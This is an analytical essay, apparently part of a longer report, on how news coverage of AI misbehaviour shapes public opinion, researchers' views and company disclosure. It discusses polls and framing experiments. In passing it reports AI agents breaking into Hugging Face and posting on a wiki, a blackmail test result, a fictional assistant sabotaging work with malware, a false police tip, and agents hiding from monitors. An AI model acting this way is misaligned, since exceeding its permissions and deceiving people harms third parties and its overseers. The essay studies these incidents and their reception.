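The phrase "media effect" can also mean either any effect of news reports or only the effect of how they frame events. Almost nobody saw OpenAI's agents posting on a German wiki, so the incident could affect public opinion only through reports of it. But any effect may have come from the bare fact that the agents did this, which any accurate report would have included. Framing had an effect only if another accurate account would have led people to a different conclusion. National polls can't separate the effect of framing from the effect of the fact itself.

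Differences between political groups suggest that people don't simply absorb what they read. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change, after weighting, would be about 10 points, so a 19-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. Liberals may have read more of the coverage or trusted it more. Conservatives may also have followed President Trump, who opposed a slowdown because of competition with China. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in a poll of 18–21 September that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

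A steady national average can hide opposite changes in different groups. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey in which overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it stood at 46%. Over the same period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Quinnipiac's steady result between March and September could hide a similar split. The coverage might have alarmed one group while another came to see AI as a national strength.

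Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly and recording which outlets they follow. If readers of a newsletter that covered the wiki incident became more worried than similar people who hadn't heard of it, that would be better evidence that coverage changes beliefs than a national average is. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because people who subscribe to AI newsletters differ from those who don't.

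### What experiments show

In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) randomly assigned 1,151 people, chosen to match the German workforce in age and gender, to read one of six mock newspaper articles about robots that work beside people in factories. Random assignment should make the groups similar apart from the article they read. Each article covered safety, jobs or workers' autonomy, and was either positive or negative. For example, the positive safety article said that serious injuries would fall by 30%, and the negative one said they would rise by 30%.

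The participants noticed the difference in framing, which explained about 38% of the variation in how they rated the articles but only about 5% of the variation in how they rated the robots' risks, benefits and overall value. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who read a positive article rated the robots' value at 60.0 on average, and those who read a negative one rated it at 56.8. That gap is about 0.16 standard deviations, so the two groups' ratings overlapped almost completely. The effect on perceived risk was larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The published averages for risk show the opposite of the effect described in the text, probably because they are scores for safety.

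Even these small effects may overstate the power of framing, because the two versions made opposite factual claims. A person who reads that robots will cause more injuries has a good reason to think them less safe, however neutral the wording. Brauner and colleagues also had no group that read a neutral article or no article, so their results don't show whether the good news reassured people or the bad news worried them. On the other hand, each participant read only a few sentences once. Someone who gets a newsletter every weekday could read about dozens of incidents in a year, and a study of a single article can't measure the effect of that.

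The evidence that one AI's misconduct affects people's view of other AIs is stronger. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) ran two experiments in which American adults read a story about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant downloads malicious software so that it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues get into trouble. In the other, it downloads ordinary software and does its job. Some participants read that the assistant was human and others that it was an AI. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various bad things.

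In the first experiment, with 720 people, the misconduct lowered opinions of both chatbot assistants and human ones. In the second, 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal and then rated AIs in general and humans in general:

| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general, after reading about an AI | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general, after reading about a human | 4.05 | 4.15 |

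The rise for AIs is about 0.8 standard deviations, several times the effects in the German study. One human's bad behaviour hardly changed what people thought of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this is because people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how varied humans are. They cite 13 earlier experiments by Chiara Longoni and co-authors, in which people generalised more from one AI's mistakes about welfare payments than from a human official's.

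The researchers call this a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly. Participants' expectations of wrongdoing did rise more for AIs, but even after the sabotage they expected less of it from AIs than from humans in general. Generalising more from one AI than from one person may also be rational, because millions of copies of one model have the same training and may share its faults, while two people who do the same job may have little else in common. Generalising from one company's model to every AI is less reasonable, although several companies' agents did misbehave in similar ways in 2026.

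If readers generalise as easily as these results suggest, even a careful bug story about one product, and not just a safety warning, can leave people thinking worse of AI as a whole. But a good bug story names the company, the technical cause and the repair, and Ezal's story mentions none of these. Such details might stop readers from generalising, or readers might ignore them. Participants were also told outright that the AI had acted deliberately, and their opinions were measured immediately afterwards. The effect could well fade within a week.

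Neither experiment presents one real incident to some people as a bug and to others as a warning about AI in general. A fair test would have to give both groups the same facts and vary only the emphasis. For instance, one version of the goblin story could open with OpenAI's fix and the other with the habit's spread beyond the personality that caused it. Researchers would then ask both groups about ChatGPT and about other companies' chatbots. If the groups differed only in their opinion of other companies' chatbots, the emphasis would have changed how far people generalised from the incident.

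*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tests whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI does today, as critics such as Karl Bode argue. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms, which already worried people more. This is good evidence that the critics are wrong about what individuals worry about, but it doesn't settle whether extinction stories take up space that editors, or time that legislators, would otherwise give to other harms.

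### Worry, trust, rules and understanding

People can react to a misbehaviour story in several ways, and one reaction doesn't imply another. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 2,011 voters in which 56% had a favourable view of AI, and presents this as a contrast to media controversies. Most people could still want AI under firmer control, just as many people like cars and also want speed limits.

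Worry also differs from importance, which McCombs and Shaw measured in their study of agenda-setting. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. Jain concludes in the title that these voters "don't care", but they may feel unable to do anything about it, as Theusch did. The poll took place before the break-in, so it can't show whether the later coverage led voters to rank AI higher.

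In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll, only about a quarter thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. This may be because people find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, or because they had heard similar warnings from people they trust more. Quinnipiac's trends show that distrust of those leading AI was already growing in the year before March 2026, so the summer's incidents can't have started it.

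Support for AI rules is high across party lines. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But about 4 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, which means many supporters of rules don't trust the people who would write them.

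Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found in a 2023 survey that people who saw more risk in AI, or had more trust in government, were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to. A story that a company had hidden an incident might therefore increase support for rules by reducing trust in the company, even among readers who didn't become more afraid of AI. But these are correlations, and people who already favour regulation may distrust companies for that reason. Bullock and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko, in which framing automation as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating AI among people who knew more about technology.

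The polls are least informative about whether people understand alignment. In a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, Rutgers found that 59% thought they grasped the basics of AI, but the average score on a 12-statement test was 48%. The sample wasn't random, and the test covered AI in general. To find out what people learn from misbehaviour stories, a pollster could ask whether the engineer in the Claude blackmail test was a real person, or whether OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The September polls mostly measured how worried people were and what they wanted done. Someone who answers "very concerned" is counted in Quinnipiac's 73% whether they believe Claude blackmailed a real engineer or have read METR's investigation.

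## Does coverage change how developers, researchers and AI companies treat alignment?

There is little direct evidence. Nobody appears to have tracked engineers, researchers or companies over the course of a misbehaviour story and compared them with others who missed it. The indirect evidence consists of a few surveys of what practitioners read or believe, two large studies of how people argue about AI, and the companies' own publications, which can be compared with the dates of the headlines.

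Experiments on the general public are a poor substitute for studies of experts, because experts see AI differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate a selection of 71 possible developments in AI. The experts thought the developments more likely, saw less risk in them, and gave risk less weight when judging the developments' overall value. A story that alarms a newspaper reader may not alarm someone who builds models, either because they know the alarm is unwarranted or because they have got used to the risk.

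### What engineers read

Yaron (2025), in *The 2025 AI Engineering Report*, asked engineers which newsletters and podcasts they actively learned something from at least once a month. *Latent Space* came top for both newsletters and podcasts, but Yaron ran the survey in partnership with *Latent Space* and admits that this introduces some bias. The 500 respondents also included people attending or watching a conference for AI engineers, and asking what engineers "learn something from" probably favours technical media over general news.

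Devographics' *State of AI 2025* (2025) asked slightly better questions: which newsletters developers read to keep up with AI news, and which podcasts they used to learn about AI. However, the survey closed on 10 March 2025, before the year's best-known misbehaviour stories. To measure influence, a survey would also have to ask whether anything people read had changed how they work.

Engineers' use of agents provides some evidence of whether coverage changes their behaviour. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, reports that among respondents building with agents, the share whose agents could change data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. The first survey predates Claude 4, so the blackmail headlines came between the two. Frightening coverage evidently didn't stop engineers from giving agents more power. It may have made them more careful, since the most common safeguards were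 human approval and limits on permissions. But an engineer whose own agent had deleted the wrong file would choose the same safeguards without reading any news. In Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), 61% said that hallucinations were where agents failed or frustrated them most, a problem they would encounter at work.

### What researchers believe

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers, about 4% of those invited. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left to answer in their own words, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Hype (5.1%) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) were also each named more often than alignment.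 According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the 3% with the prominence of existential risk in media and policy. If that contrast is right, heavy coverage of extinction had not made it researchers' main worry. But Allaham and colleagues found that existential risks ranked fifth of six categories in news about AI harms, so researchers' priorities may be closer to the news than the contrast suggests. Disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the top three harms for both researchers and the British public when they picked from a list. The two groups may have read the same stories or noticed the same problems independently.

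Asking people only for their biggest worry also hides their other worries. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 77% of a much smaller group of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone could easily agree with that and still name misinformation as their biggest worry.

Neither result shows where the beliefs came from. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and co-authors, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, comes closest. It tested whether scientists' views of risk and benefit were associated with how much news they consumed, their politics and their deference to scientific authority. Even a strong link to news wouldn't show that news caused those views, because people who are already worried may seek out worrying news. It would also help to ask about earlier exposure. *Views on AI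 Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard how much they had already heard or read about the arguments.

Field came closer to testing influence. The 111 participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay on the near future was the most vivid. The fourth, meant as a neutral baseline, was a *WIRED* article about a way to block malicious use of AI. Concern rose slightly overall, but the data were too weak to show that the readings caused the rise.

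Field suggests that experts may resist changing their minds, but the study was too small to establish that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(1/22 + 1/22), or about 0.30 points, so a difference of less than about 0.6 points wouldn't be statistically significant. An article that moved experts by half a point would be very persuasive, but this study would probably have missed the effect. The study also had no group that read nothing.

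The study also found that only 21% of the experts knew the concept of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea behind Hinton's argument about self-preservation. Experts who knew it better were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks, and Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. If so, news that explained the concept might change minds, but the correlation is only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

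### What disagreements about AI turn on

Koçak and colleagues looked for the points where the reasoning of people who disagree about AI diverges. They used language models to break down what guests said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into conclusions and the premises behind them, including some unstated premises. The models then sorted the premises into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.

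On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, giving 9,222 pairs, and dropped 40 in which both came from the same person. The models classified 82% of the remaining pairs as contradictory. The researchers then looked for the "root" disagreements in each pair, those that didn't simply follow from another disagreement. If guests were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two columns below would match.

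| Type of premise | Share of premises used | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence, and that people won't get a second chance if control fails.

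This suggests that another accurate report of an incident will often leave such a disagreement unchanged. An optimist and a pessimist can accept the same facts about the Hugging Face break-in, with the optimist pointing out that the companies stopped the agents and the pessimist expecting that nobody will stop the next ones. A report that explains why the agents acted as they did, as METR's did, bears more directly on the causal questions that divide people. Such an explanation is hard to fit into a digest. Even in interviews lasting hours, the guests left about a third of their causal premises unstated.

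Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, which suggests the extraction was reliable. Sorting disagreements into types is harder, because a claim such as "agents will learn to hide from monitors" is partly a forecast and partly a claim about causes. The pattern also seemed to vary by topic, with definitions and values mattering more when guests discussed relationships between people and AI, though the sample was too small to be sure.

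The study can't show influence in either direction. Koçak and colleagues didn't survey listeners, and they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. A guest might have taken an argument from a newspaper, their own research or an earlier guest.

Anthis and colleagues studied a broader range of people and texts, starting with 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. From each article they kept only the text within two sentences of an AI-related term. Software then grouped words that appear in similar contexts into topics such as "Job Replacement", "Existential Risk" and "Humanlikeness". The lead author discussed these topics with AI professionals in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times.

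The professionals repeatedly disagreed about whether to build AI from rules or let abilities emerge from data, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a co-worker, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. They also struggled to keep up with the field, explain it to outsiders, decide who was responsible for harm and weigh competing goals. They tended to say somebody else should make the difficult trade-offs. An engineer who thinks that way could read daily reports of misbehaving agents without seeing them as a reason to change anything.

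Some of the interviews suggest that alarming language can backfire. A participant with the pseudonym Sergio said of words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". Anthis and colleagues argue that warnings can also excite investors, because a message like "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can lose the call for regulation as people pass it on. They cite Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If that is right, a warning about AI had an enormous effect on the industry, opposite to the one intended. But this is a single anecdote, and Yudkowsky was making arguments, not reporting news.

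The same themes appear in the articles and the interviews, but this doesn't show that professionals get their ideas from the press, because the interviewer mostly asked about topics that the software had found in the articles and posts. Anthis and colleagues say they didn't measure whether frames affect how AI develops. Their interviews ended in 2023, so they don't cover reactions to the later cases.

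### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel had spent more time on the agent incidents than almost anyone. He discussed the break-in on his podcast and wrote the essay about "agent civilizations". If a steady supply of misbehaviour stories changes how people think about AI, it should have changed his views. He changed his mind about one important question that autumn, but gave a reason other than those stories.

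Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He based this largely on how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That is a sensible basis for forecasting ability, since a proof is direct evidence of what a system can do. An agent breaking into a server is weaker evidence, because it may reflect poor supervision more than the agent's ability.

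Patel changed his view about how soon very capable AI will arrive, not about how well developers can control it, and the incidents may have affected his opinion on control. People also don't always know what persuaded them. Still, anyone who knew only that his more urgent forecast followed a summer of alarming stories could easily have wrongly concluded that the stories caused it.

### Do bad headlines make companies more secretive?

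Sharon Goldman feared that lurid stories would lead AI companies to keep quiet. But bad press could also push them to test and publish more, to repair their reputations or keep regulators away. The table lists some prominent examples from three developers.

| Date | Company | What it published | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google | A thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weeks after launch |
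| April 2025 | OpenAI | No system card for GPT-4.1 | Not applicable |
| April–May 2025 | OpenAI | Two explanations of GPT-4o's flattery | Four and seven days after the update |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | A 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 | At launch |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | An admission about the break-in at Hugging Face, then two technical reports | Eight days after the attack ended, then several weeks |
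| September 2026 | OpenAI | Six more cases and a procedure for disclosing others | Up to 11 months |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Claude's unintended actions on real websites | About two months for the false police tip |

Anthropic is the best counterexample to the first prediction. It got some of the worst headlines of 2025 for publishing the blackmail result, but it kept reporting embarrassing behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April, along with separate risk reports in February and August. The Mythos Preview card supplied more than half of the public cases in METR's catalogue.

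OpenAI's record is more mixed. It explained the flattery more fully after its first account was criticised, but it acknowledged the wiki incident only after outside researchers exposed it. The six cases and the new procedure followed about two weeks later.

That sequence fits the second prediction, but OpenAI seems to have responded because outsiders had found something. It might have responded the same way to a private letter from the researchers, or to Senator Blumenthal's letter, which arrived a week before the six cases. Coverage may have contributed by bringing the matter to politicians' attention. It is harder to attribute any effect to the tone of the coverage, since even a dry report would have revealed the wiki posts.

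A longer list of incidents also doesn't mean that a company is more open. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents in one year and publishes 10, then has 60 the next year and publishes 15. It has published 50% more incidents but become less open, because the share it publishes has fallen from a half to a quarter. Companies ran many more agents in 2026 than in 2025, so they probably had more incidents to disclose, but only they know how many they left out.

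New laws could also explain why system cards became more routine. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess their risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. These laws can't explain Anthropic's long card of May 2025, which came out before either requirement took effect. They also don't fully explain OpenAI's disclosures in September 2026, because developers have to report incidents only to officials.

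Extra testing is just as hard to attribute to the press. Anthropic later trained models specifically against scenarios like the blackmail test, but it knew about the behaviour before any reporter did and had its own reasons to fix it. It decided to suspend internet access for evaluations because of what Claude had done on real websites. Companies may also adjust to coverage in advance. Anthropic wanted blackmail results that would impress policymakers, which is better evidence that media considerations affect alignment research than anything in the table. In both predictions, the company acts only after the coverage appears, so neither accounts for this.

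Researchers could use the laws as one way to separate these causes, because the laws apply to every large developer from the same date, while a scandal usually affects one company first. They could record the length of each system card, the delay before each incident report and the share of findings that reflect badly on the developer. If all the companies changed when a law took effect, the law would be the likelier cause. If one company changed soon after bad headlines and its rivals didn't, the coverage would be a likelier cause than the law, though the incident itself could also explain the change.
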